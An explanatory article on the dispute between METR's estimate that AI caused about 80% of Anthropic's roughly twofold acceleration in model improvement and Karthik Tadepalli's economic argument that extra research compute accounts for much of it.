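# Did AI or research compute speed up Anthropic's AI development? The LessWrong analysis of METR's estimate

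## What is the disagreement about?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, uses those models to help build their successors. In November 2026 two analysts disagreed about how much this practice had sped up the company's progress. The evaluation group METR published first, releasing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, and guessed that AI had caused most of the speed-up, perhaps about 80%.

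The economist Karthik Tadepalli replied on 28 November on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in AI and its risks. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argued that a lab whose researchers work faster thanks to AI has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for their experiments. If that computing power is counted as a separate cause, AI's share of the speed-up falls below 50%.

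Tadepalli's post accepts METR's estimate as a starting point and disputes only how much of Anthropic's speedup came from AI and how much from research compute. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's 80% figure is tentative, and that METR thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025. The dispute is therefore between a rough judgment and a simple economic model. It also bears on policy, since Tadepalli thinks the lower figure favours regulations that restrict computing power for research.

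### The parties and the reception

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that is funded by donations. It takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it does accept free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). METR lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among its past partners. For this assessment, its staff spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed the company's employees. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check how METR reached its conclusions.

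Tadepalli, one of those outsiders, is a research scholar with an economics doctorate from Berkeley who works on the economic effects of transformative AI, according to GovAI's profile *Karthik Tadepalli*. GovAI is a nonprofit that studies how societies should govern AI. Before the LessWrong post, Tadepalli had published an explainer of METR's report on a personal blog. Roots of Progress Institute's *Karthik Tadepalli* lists the post next to an essay on how governments could ban recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems.

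METR's report got much more attention than Tadepalli's post. The Associated Press covered the report on the day it came out. Four days later, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report had led many people to expect powerful AI sooner (RSI is short for recursive self-improvement). Mowshowitz was not surprised, but pointed out that Ryan Greenblatt, whose model of research Tadepalli later borrowed, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. On the day it appeared, Tadepalli's post had one comment and a score of 3 from readers' votes. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), on a website written by an AI model, covered the post the same day.

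### From an idea to a better model

An AI model of this kind gets its abilities from training, a very large computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well on large amounts of data and many practice tasks. Much of a lab's research consists of looking for changes that improve training, such as different data, a different model structure, or a different training procedure. Nobody can reliably tell which changes will help without testing them. So a researcher proposes a change, writes the code for it (or has an AI write it), trains one small model with the change and another without it, and compares the two. Researchers then test the changes that helped in larger experiments, and use those that still help in the large training run that produces the model for customers.

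The bigger tests are necessary because small ones can mislead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, gives an example in its newsletter. In an experiment with about 10^15 arithmetic operations, an older design called the LSTM would have needed 6.3 times as much computation to match the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. With thirty times as many operations, it would have needed 26 times as much. A lab that had looked only at the first result would have badly underrated the improvement.

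Suppose a team has ten proposed changes to its training method and enough chips to test three of them this month. One change in five helps, but nobody knows which, so three tests will yield 0.6 useful changes on average. Then the team gets an AI assistant that writes code so fast that twenty changes are ready to test instead of ten. The team still has chips for only three tests, so it still finds about 0.6 useful changes, or a little more if the researchers can pick a more promising three from the longer list. To find 1.2, it would need enough chips for six tests.

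The assistant looks far more valuable when the team is short of researchers' time instead of chips. If the team has chips for ten tests but its researchers only have time to code three changes, an assistant that doubles their coding speed also doubles the number of tests, without any extra chips. Economists call inputs like these complements. As Tadepalli writes of researchers and chips, each "is only as useful as the other allows".

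Real labs can adapt more than the imaginary team can. Researchers with spare time can design smaller and cleverer tests, and a lab with spare chips can test ideas that are unlikely to work. But a well-run lab will not stay at either extreme for long. When AI makes code plentiful, the obvious next step is to find more chips to run it on, and Tadepalli thinks METR's 80% omits this step.

### What a lab's chips do

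Experiments compete for chips with large training runs and with serving customers, which means running finished models to answer their requests. A newer use of chips is running AI agents for the lab's own staff. These programs carry out long tasks, such as writing and debugging code, with little supervision. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for public reporting by AI companies, similarly divides workloads into R&D, "internal inference" (running models for staff), "external inference" (running them for customers), and monitoring, such as scanning for misuse.

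Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, has described software that lets the company shift its computing power between developing models, serving customers and speeding up its own work, according to the interview notes in Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. A lab that wants more experiments can therefore take chips from other uses without waiting for a new data centre, but it loses the work those chips were doing, which may well have been earning money.

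People use "R&D compute" in two senses. Tadepalli means the computing power that runs tests of ideas. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, also include the final training run. They estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went on the final runs of models it released. MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies, disclosed their spending in order to list on the stock market. Final runs took 22.6% of the total at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated data, unreleased models and other research.

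These are shares of spending. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the computation performed, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do. None of the three companies is Anthropic, but if Anthropic is similar, final runs are a small part of its research spending, and it could change the rest considerably without changing the final runs much.

Chan and Huamani write that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute, the computing power used to produce a particular model, as the reason for the acceleration. METR's finding would still be true if a lab tripled the number of chips it uses for experiments while its training runs grew at the usual pace.

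Anthropic has published little about how it divides its own compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the public should be able to track. The company estimated that in the week of 13 to 20 July, AI-driven research and development took about 12% of its AI R&D compute and safety work about 6%, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These percentages for a single week don't show how large the total was or whether it had been growing.

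### Rates, levels and shares

Researchers call it software progress when better algorithms or data let a lab reach the same capability with less training compute. If a new way of filtering data lets a lab do this with a third of the compute, the efficiency gain is threefold. "Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A lab that doubles its training compute and triples its efficiency has six times the effective compute, and can expect a model roughly as capable as one trained with six times the compute using the old methods.

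Software progress is fast, but its exact rate is uncertain. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The essay also argues that most of the gain may come from better data, and less from new algorithms than people tend to assume.

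The formula for effective compute includes efficiency gains and the size of the training run, but not the compute a lab uses on experiments to find those gains. A gain that took a thousand experiments therefore counts the same as an equal gain that took none. If training compute did not grow any faster, as METR found, then Anthropic's acceleration presumably came from faster software progress. Researchers and experiments produce that progress together, and the formula cannot separate their contributions.

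AI's effect on the researchers has its own measure, researcher uplift, which Tadepalli's argument represents by the letter K. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about the Claude model Mythos, gives a careful definition. An uplift of 4 means that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI systems and giving them up in exchange for technical staff who somehow got through four hours of work in every hour, meetings and thinking included. (The post considers it very unlikely that the true figure was that high.)

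Uplift of this kind speeds up research by less than it speeds up the researchers, because they still have to wait for the same chips. A researcher writing in July for METR (2026) guessed that, without any increase in compute, overall R&D would double in speed only at an uplift of around 3.5. Both sides of the dispute can agree that AI makes researchers faster and that the lab as a whole speeds up by less. They disagree about how much of the lab's speed-up came from faster researchers and how much came from the extra experiments the lab ran for them.

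"Acceleration" here means the current rate of progress divided by the earlier rate, which is easy to confuse with the level a lab has reached. Suppose a test score stands at 100 and has been rising by 10 points a year. If the pace doubles, the score after one year is 120 instead of 110, which doesn't make the new model twice as good as the old one. If the pace then drops back to 10 points a year, the acceleration is over but the lab keeps the extra 10 points. METR also compared rates, and found that Anthropic appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, in the past year as in the two years before.

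When a quantity grows by multiplication, doubling its pace more than doubles its growth over a year. If a lab's efficiency used to triple every year and now triples every six months, it now grows ninefold in a year.

The percentages in the dispute are shares of the acceleration, not of all the progress in a year. In the example with test scores, the year's progress is 20 points, and the acceleration is the 10 extra points. On the plainest reading, METR's guess of 80% attributes about 8 of those 10 points to AI, while Tadepalli's reply attributes fewer than 5. Leaving aside any help AI was already giving at the old pace, AI would account for 40% of the year's progress by METR's guess and less than a quarter by Tadepalli's.

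## What did METR find at Anthropic, and where does the 80% come from?

METR had to find out whether Anthropic's AI development had sped up before it could guess how much of the speedup AI had caused. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

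METR called this access "unprecedented" in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. It included benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models, the company's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of how a future model would perform. METR also saw figures on the two main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success.

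However, the evaluators worked from records and conversations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so they relied on test results from Anthropic. Anthropic could refuse individual data requests, though METR received more data than it had expected. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions.

### How test scores become a pace

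The main public evidence for an acceleration comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI built the original index because no single benchmark stays useful for long. Today's models get nearly everything right on many tests that were hard in 2024, and models from early 2024 would fail most of any test difficult enough to challenge current ones.

Epoch's method resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assigns each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and looks for the values that best fit all the scores at once, on the assumption that

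expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it.

Suppose an older model scores 50% on an old test and 5% on a new one, while a newer model scores 97% and 60%. The newer model is too close to a perfect score on the old test for that result to show much about its capability, and the older model's score on the new test is similarly uninformative because it is so low. But with *a* set to 1 for both tests, a capability gap of about 3.4 units fits all four scores well. Enough overlapping tests can put models that are years apart on the same scale.

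METR then compared two slopes: how fast the scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025, and how fast they have risen since. The second slope divided by the first is the acceleration. (Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, describes the earlier period as the previous twelve months. Bot Mutiny and Mowshowitz both give March 2024 as the start.)

A ratio of slopes doesn't depend on the size of the unit, but it measures acceleration correctly only if a one-point gain represents as much progress near the top of the scale as near the bottom. Nobody has an independent measure of capability to check this against. The acceleration will look too large if the scale exaggerates differences between the strongest models, and too small if it understates them.

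### Estimates from 1.1 to 2.9

Bot Mutiny reports that METR used this method to estimate that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval accounts for scatter in the scores under one analysis. When METR changed the analysis, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If the true figure were 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration for AI or chips to explain.

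METR's overall judgment, based partly on evidence that isn't public, is that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the old rate. METR calls this highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. That range reflects what the evaluators would find surprising, not a statistical calculation, although Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff on the project shared the judgment, though apparently not all.

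The conclusion covers "well-specified tasks", which have a clear goal and a result that someone can check. METR is uncertain how far progress on these tasks carries over to broader real-world abilities. Benchmarks consist almost entirely of well-specified tasks, unlike much ordinary work.

The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the gap. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a correction and 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing them with competitors' models would presumably understate Anthropic's progress, and 1.9 would be closer to the truth. Which figure is right matters a lot to the dispute over causes, because there is less than half as much extra progress to explain at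 1.4 as at 1.9.

Including the most recent unreleased models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had given in the technical document for one of its Haiku models. These internal models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace, which Mowshowitz writes is a case someone could make from the public models alone. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) reports that one internal model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, is more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company has decided not to release it.

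A model that is never released to the public has no launch date, but Brinsa explains that METR could place such models on the same timeline as the others by using the day most Anthropic employees got access. The choice of dates affects the slope, which is points gained divided by time taken. A constant delay between internal use and release would not change the slope. But if Anthropic had started to hold its models back for longer, using launch dates would make its recent progress look slower than it was.

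Many of the benchmarks are also close to saturation, the point at which the best models get nearly every question right. Under the formula above, going from 98% to 99% takes as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 67%. So when scores are near the top, a few questions with wrong answer keys can change a model's estimated capability a lot. Such questions tend to hide progress, because even a perfect model would lose marks on them. They also make the newest part of the slope depend on the few hard tests that remain.

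Anthropic had the same problem by August, when it reported that its most concrete task-based tests were beginning to saturate and that this made it less confident in its own estimate, according to Benzinga (2026). METR's researchers have this problem with public models too. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are increasingly hard to measure.

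METR also mentions that Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. For the industry as a whole, the earlier period was fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. Nearly all of METR's baseline falls after that date. If Anthropic followed the same trend, METR compared Anthropic's past year with a period that was already fast by historical standards.

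Epoch AI links that earlier speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and to the growing use of reinforcement learning. AI systems could have done little of the research behind it, because those of early 2024 were far weaker than today's. Since the pace of progress has already nearly doubled once without much help from AI, a second doubling does not by itself show that AI was responsible.

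### What METR says about the causes

METR needed other evidence for its guess of about 80%, and readers cannot see that evidence. Cotra (2026), who had read only the public version, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted the reasons for crediting AI. No one has published a calculation that derives the 80% from data, or a breakdown of AI's contribution by stage of training.

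METR's 80% guess applies to the current acceleration, not to the speed-up of late 2025. According to Cotra's summary of METR's view, the pace may have picked up for a mix of reasons, but AI is probably the main reason it is still high. Tadepalli describes the 80% as a share of the acceleration "in the past year", which is a little broader than what METR claimed. This does not affect the logic of Tadepalli's argument, but even on METR's view, AI may have caused less than 80% of the past year's extra progress. For example, if AI's share was 40% in the first three months and 80% in the following nine, the average over the year would be 70%.

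The amount AI adds also depends on the size of the acceleration, because the 80% is a share of it. If 80% is exactly right and Anthropic is moving at 1.3 times its old pace, AI adds 0.24 times the old pace. At three times the old pace, AI adds 1.6 times the old pace, nearly seven times as much. Neither figure for the acceleration would surprise METR.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers spoke of "signs of life" that suggested this could come soon. For now, METR's guess of 80% mostly reflects people getting more done with AI's help. In Tadepalli's account, these people would also need more chips.

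METR is much more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If that is right, software progress must have sped up more than overall progress did.

Let *c* be the yearly growth in effective compute from larger training runs, and *s* the growth from better methods, both measured in factors of ten. The old pace was *c* + *s*. If the overall pace doubles while *c* stays the same, better methods must now contribute 2(*c* + *s*) − *c*, or 2*s* + *c*. Dividing by the old *s* gives an acceleration of 2 + *c*/*s*. If training runs used to contribute half as much as better methods, software progress is now 2.5 times as fast as before. If the two contributed equally, it is three times as fast.

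Cotra arrives at the same range of perhaps 2.5 to 3. The calculation assumes that multiplying effective compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points to the index, which is at best roughly true. Still, anyone dividing the credit between AI and research compute has to explain a larger acceleration than the headline figure of two.

METR published very little about the compute used for experiments. According to Barlark, Tadepalli counts only two statements in METR's report that bear on R&D compute. One is the statement about training compute, which leaves open whether Anthropic gave more chips to experiments. The other is that METR foresaw no significant bottlenecks in experiment compute over the next twelve months.

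The second statement is a forecast, and it could be true for several reasons. Anthropic might already have had more chips for experiments than its researchers could use. The researchers might be learning more from each experiment and so need fewer. Or Anthropic might be able to buy chips, or move them from other work, as fast as its researchers need them. Tadepalli assumes the last of these, the only one that requires R&D compute to grow along with the researchers' output.

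At least one employee whom METR quotes described ideas and compute as the remaining bottlenecks, which is hard to reconcile with a surplus of chips, although a researcher can be short of chips today and still expect to have enough next year. METR's forecast doesn't show how many chips Anthropic gave to experiments in either of the past two years, and Tadepalli's argument depends on the change from one year to the next. METR also hasn't made clear whether the acceleration "due to AI" would include the contribution of chips that Anthropic bought because AI had made its researchers faster.

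### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. It said it wanted to take out confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". The agreement let METR tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

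According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence METR could not discuss includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. A reader would want most of these to check the 80%. Estimates of algorithmic progress would show directly how much faster Anthropic's methods were improving, so readers would not have to infer it from benchmark scores. Details of bottlenecks might show whether researchers had been waiting for code, ideas or chips. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

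The strength of the redacted evidence is open to interpretation. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that it has a stronger case than the one it had permission to publish. That may be true of the case that Anthropic sped up at all, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what to make of it as a whole. Another evaluator with the same documents might therefore agree that Anthropic had sped up and still put AI's share well above or below 80%.

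METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion, so METR has not verified the split. The check might not have settled the present dispute, because capabilities research includes both experiments and large training runs, and Tadepalli's question is how the experiments alone grew over time. But it would have given an outside group a reason to look closely at how Anthropic uses its chips.

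METR also disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, which gives any evaluator in its position some reason to soften its criticism. However, Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it was at least not trying to confirm something it already believed.

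### The companion review

On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written in the public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less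 than two".

This was an improvement on the previous round. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February Risk Report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

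Anthropic's factor and METR's are closer than they look because they measure different things. Anthropic compared its research pace with what it would be without AI, as Benzinga describes it, while METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its earlier one. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI it would move at 1.2 times the old pace, which means AI multiplies its speed by about 1.7. METR's central numbers are therefore consistent with Anthropic's public statement that the factor was below two.

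## How does the post bring AI's share below half?

Anthropic has not published how many chips it gave to experiments in each of the past two years, so Tadepalli reasons from incentives. The argument combines a formula for how researchers and chips produce software progress with an assumption that Anthropic spends its money sensibly. Together they imply that a lab whose researchers become twice as productive should also double the computing power it uses for experiments. The chips would then account for nearly half of the speed-up.

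### Greenblatt's formula

The formula comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Labour is the effective work of the lab's researchers, including whatever AI adds to it. If AI doubles labour while the chips for experiments stay the same, software progress is 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as fast. If the lab doubles those chips while labour stays the same, progress is 2^0.45, or about 1.37, times as fast. Doubling both makes progress twice as fast.

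Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. Under Greenblatt's formula, extra labour always helps, but by less and less, whereas faster coding was worth almost nothing to the team in the example with chips for only three tests. Researchers who work four times as fast make software progress a little more than twice as fast, and those who work sixteen times as fast make it about 4.6 times as fast.

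Greenblatt published the formula for a different purpose, in an appendix to Redwood Research's post on Claude Mythos. Anthropic had seemed to report a fourfold gain in staff productivity in its technical document for Mythos Preview, and Greenblatt calculated that if this were literally true, overall AI progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. That is lower than the figure for software progress because Greenblatt attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and the rest to larger training runs.

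The two exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that a lab with X times the labour speed and X times the experiment compute would progress X times as fast. This is plausible, since if every person and every chip ran twice as fast, the lab would get through two months of work in one. Buying twice as many chips isn't quite the same, because an experiment that takes three weeks on a hundred chips may not finish in half the time on two hundred. Greenblatt sets this difference aside and doubts that it matters much in practice.

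The exponents, 0.55 and 0.45, are much less well supported. Greenblatt introduces them with "I tend to think", and the appendix gives no data for them. Greenblatt also calls exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 "somewhat plausible", in either order, and says the choice makes a big difference to the result. The formula is meant for changes of less than about thirtyfold. Beyond that, Greenblatt thinks the true relationship might look quite different.

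Other analysts use similar numbers, but this adds little support because the numbers are the judgments of a few people who read one another's work. None of them has measured the exponents at a frontier lab. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the July note on researcher uplift for METR, took the exponents from Greenblatt and warned that colleagues disagreed with the note's modelling assumptions. Cotra treats labour and experiment compute as about equally important, and thanks Greenblatt for help with the modelling. Greenblatt describes the formula as a simplified version of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, with somewhat different constants. Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers must work about 5.3 times as fast to double overall AI progress if the lab's compute grows no faster than usual. Greenblatt believes the AI Futures Project's model would require them to work about eight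 times as fast.

### Why faster researchers call for more chips

Suppose that the number of researchers, the price of computing power and the value the lab puts on progress all stay the same. Let *L* be labour, *C* the R&D compute, *p* the price of a unit of compute, and *v* the value of a unit of software progress. What the lab gains from its experiments, after paying for the compute, is

*v* × *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45 − *p* × *C*

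The lab should keep adding compute as long as the next unit brings in more than it costs, and stop when the two are equal. The value of the next unit is the slope of the first term as *C* grows, so the lab should stop at the point where

0.45 × *v* × (*L* / *C*)^0.55 = *p*

Labour and compute appear in this condition only as a ratio, so the best ratio of labour to compute stays the same if *v* and *p* do not change. When AI multiplies labour by *K*, the lab therefore does best to multiply its R&D compute by *K* as well. Software progress then speeds up by a factor of *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*.

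For *K* = 2, the table shows what happens as the lab adds chips after AI has doubled its researchers' output. It compares everything with the situation before AI.

| R&D compute | Pace of software progress | Value of one more unit of compute, relative to its price |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.46× | 1.46 |
| 1.5× | 1.76× | 1.17 |
| 2× | 2.00× | 1.00 |
| 3× | 2.40× | 0.80 |

If the lab bought no more compute, the next unit would be worth 46% more than it costs. At 1.5 times the original amount, the next unit would still be worth 17% more than it costs. At double, it would be worth just what it costs, and at triple, only 80% of its cost. Labour alone raises the pace to 1.46 times the old one, and the added compute multiplies that by a further 1.37.

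This is the reasoning behind Tadepalli's claim that Anthropic had "a strong incentive to scale up its R&D compute". It relies on a constant price, but additional chips may cost more per unit, for example if the lab has to take them from paying customers.

Holding the value of progress constant also matters, because the best amount of compute is sensitive to that value. By the same formula, a lab that came to value progress 50% more, perhaps because customers had started to pay more for better models, would slightly more than double its R&D compute even if AI did nothing for its researchers. The added compute could speed up research too, but AI's help in the lab would not be the reason the lab bought it.

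The number of researchers has to stay fixed for the formula to give a best size for the lab. If the lab could hire any number of equally good people at the same wage and buy any number of chips at the same price, and expanding was profitable, it would stay profitable however large the lab grew. Skilled researchers are scarce enough that a fixed number is a reasonable simplification. Cotra similarly assumes that Anthropic's human workforce keeps growing at roughly its old rate.

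"*K* times as much compute" means *K* times what the lab would have used without AI's help, a demanding standard in an industry that was already expanding quickly. Kwa wrote in July that compute was tripling every year. If a lab would have tripled its R&D compute in a year anyway, and AI doubled its researchers' output in that time, the formula implies that the lab should end the year with six times the compute it started with.

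The ordinary tripling would not speed up progress. Cotra explains that each new improvement takes more work to find than the last, and that in the past, growth in staff and compute made up for this and kept the pace roughly steady. Greenblatt's formula leaves this effect out because it covers only the speed of research at a given moment. To stay at a faster pace for a whole year, a lab would need its labour, its R&D compute or both to keep growing faster than they used to.

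### How much faster the researchers have to be

Extra R&D compute also reduces how much AI must be helping individual researchers to explain the faster progress. If better methods supply two thirds of progress, as Greenblatt believes, doubling the overall pace requires software progress to be 2.5 times as fast. That takes a researcher uplift of 5.3 if R&D compute stays fixed, but only 2.5 if it rises in step with labour.

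Cotra's calculation also depends on how fast compute grew. Cotra assumes that software progress became two to three times as fast while experiment compute grew no faster than before. If labour and compute are equally important, the uplift must then be the square of the acceleration, or about four to nine. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten because improvements are getting harder to find. If compute had kept up with labour, the initial range would be two to three.

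The earlier explainer of METR's report showed how AI uplift alone could make researchers fast enough to produce the acceleration, and Tadepalli does not claim otherwise. The later post argues that a lab with such fast researchers would waste money if it did not also give them more chips. A very large uplift with ordinary compute growth can produce the same rise in benchmark scores as a moderate uplift with faster compute growth.

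### Dividing the credit

When AI doubles labour and the lab responds by doubling its R&D compute, the pace of software progress doubles. There are several ways to divide this increase between the two causes. The obvious one is to add them one at a time, but AI's share then depends on which we count first, even though nothing about the lab changes. If we count labour first, the pace rises from 1 to 1.46, and then to 2 when we add compute, so AI gets 46% of the increase. If we count compute first, the pace rises from 1 to 1.37, and then to 2 when we add labour, so AI gets 63%.

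The contributions multiply, but shares have to add up. Logarithms solve this by turning multiplication into addition. The logarithm of 2 is 0.301, which is the sum of 0.166 for labour (the logarithm of 1.46) and 0.135 for compute (the logarithm of 1.37). Labour's share is therefore 55% and compute's is 45%, whichever is counted first. These shares are the exponents in Greenblatt's formula, and they are the same for every value of *K*. A simpler compromise, averaging 46% and 63%, also gives labour about 55%.

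That 55% is AI's share of the part of the acceleration that comes from AI and the added R&D compute together. AI's share of the whole acceleration also depends on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of it. If this 80% includes everything that followed from AI's help, such as the chips that Anthropic bought because of it, then AI's own share is 0.55 × 80%, or 44%, which is below half, as Tadepalli says. R&D compute's share is 0.45 × 80%, or 36%, and other causes account for the remaining 20%. In the earlier example of a test score that rises by 20 points a year instead of 10, AI would account for 4.4 of the extra points and R&D compute for 3.6.

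The 44% is less exact than it looks. METR has not said that it measured its 80% in logarithms, and it may have meant that without AI the extra progress would have been only a fifth as large. AI and the added chips would then have raised the pace from 1.2 to 2 times the old pace, a factor of 1.67, which is 74% of a doubling in logarithms. AI's share would be 41%, compute's 33%, and other causes' 26%. The difference from 44% is small compared with the uncertainty in METR's guess.

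The 36% attributed to compute includes only the chips Anthropic added in response to faster researchers. If Anthropic also expanded its experiments because it had raised more money or expected larger profits, that effect would be counted in the remaining 20%. R&D compute as a whole could therefore have contributed more than 36%.

### How far the result depends on the formula

Tadepalli writes that the headline does not depend on Greenblatt's specific equation. The step from faster researchers to more chips certainly doesn't, because it works for any formula with constant returns to scale, meaning that multiplying every input by the same number multiplies the output by that number.

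With constant returns, a lab with 200 researchers and 2,000 chips gets exactly as much done as two labs with 100 researchers and 1,000 chips each. An extra chip is equally useful in the larger lab and the smaller one, because its usefulness depends on the number of chips per researcher and not on the lab's size. If chips become less useful as each researcher gets more of them, and their price stays the same, there is one best number of chips per researcher. When AI doubles what each researcher does, the lab in effect has twice as many researchers, so the best number of chips for the lab also doubles.

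Any such formula has the form *L* × *f*(*C* / *L*), where *f* gives the progress per unit of labour. The lab buys compute until *v* × *f* ′(*C* / *L*) = *p*, where *f* ′ is the slope of *f*. This condition depends only on the ratio of compute to labour, so when labour rises by a factor *K*, compute must rise by the same factor, and progress also rises by *K*.

Kwa's note for METR compares strong complements to left and right shoes, and inputs that can replace each other to butter and margarine. If researchers and chips were exactly like left and right shoes, doubling only one of them would add nothing. The lab would still want to double both, but it would make little sense to ask what share of the resulting gain came from each.

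A less extreme formula lies between this and Greenblatt's:

rate of software progress = 1 / (0.55 / labour + 0.45 / R&D compute)

It measures both inputs relative to their levels before AI, so the old pace is 1. Here labour and compute substitute for each other less easily than in Greenblatt's version. Doubling labour alone brings the pace to 1.38, doubling compute alone brings it to 1.29, and doubling both brings it to 2. The order now matters even with logarithms, and AI gets 46% of the joint credit if labour is counted first and 63% if it is counted last. Using METR's 80%, that is 37% to 51% of the whole acceleration. A split that doesn't depend on the order is a special feature of the Cobb-Douglas function.

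Constant returns and a fixed price imply that a sensible lab would add a lot of compute, but not that AI's share is below half. AI's share is below half only if labour gets less than 62.5% of the joint credit, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%. Greenblatt's preferred exponent of 0.55 meets this condition and puts AI's share at 44%, but the 0.7 that Greenblatt also finds somewhat plausible would put it at 56%. Tadepalli's case that R&D compute mattered a great deal is therefore stronger than the case for "less than half", which depends on an exponent that Greenblatt guessed.

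### Incentives and evidence

The derivation describes what a lab would do if it used its money to best effect, but Tadepalli's conclusion also requires that Anthropic used its chips that way. A company may have every incentive to double its experiments and still take a long time to do it, because it ordered its chips long ago or has promised them to customers.

The difference matters for how others read METR's findings. Ten days before Tadepalli's post, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considered how far a shortage of compute limits what faster researchers can achieve. On the most extreme view, extra research labour barely helps unless compute also grows faster. Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, counted METR's report as evidence against that view, because Anthropic had accelerated while its training compute grew no faster than before.

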